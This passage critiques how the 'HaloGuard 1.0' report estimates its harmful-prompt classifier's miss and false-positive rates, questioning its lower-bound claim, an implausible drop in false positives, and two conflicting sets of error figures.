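Reviewing only the classifier's failures gets the miss rate about right, but makes the false-positive rate appear to fall when it should rise. *HaloGuard 1.0* calls its corrected figures a conservative lower bound because the developers didn't review every failure. The figures would be a lower bound if the labels on the unreviewed successes were all correct, but that is unlikely in benchmarks with as many wrong "harmful" labels as the developers describe.

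The reported drop in the smaller model's false-positive rate, from 4.3% to 3.2%, is also hard to explain. The developers say the number of false positives barely changed and that the pool of harmless prompts grew as they relabeled misses as harmless. To produce that drop, the pool would have to grow by about a third. But the model's reported precision of 91.8% implies nearly two harmless prompts for every harmful one. At that ratio, the relabeled misses would enlarge the pool by only about 4%. Averaging over seven benchmarks with different mixes of prompts might account for the gap.

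*HaloGuard 1.0* gives two sets of uncorrected error rates for the larger model. The set shown above has a false-positive rate of 3.5% with 9.6% of harmful prompts missed, and the other has a false-positive rate of 4.7% with 7.7% missed. The larger model's advantage over the smaller one is that it blocks fewer harmless prompts according to the first set, but that it catches more harmful ones according to the second. A developer choosing between the models would need to know which set is right, and could find out by running both models on a random sample of prompts with carefully checked labels, including prompts where the classifier and the benchmark agree.
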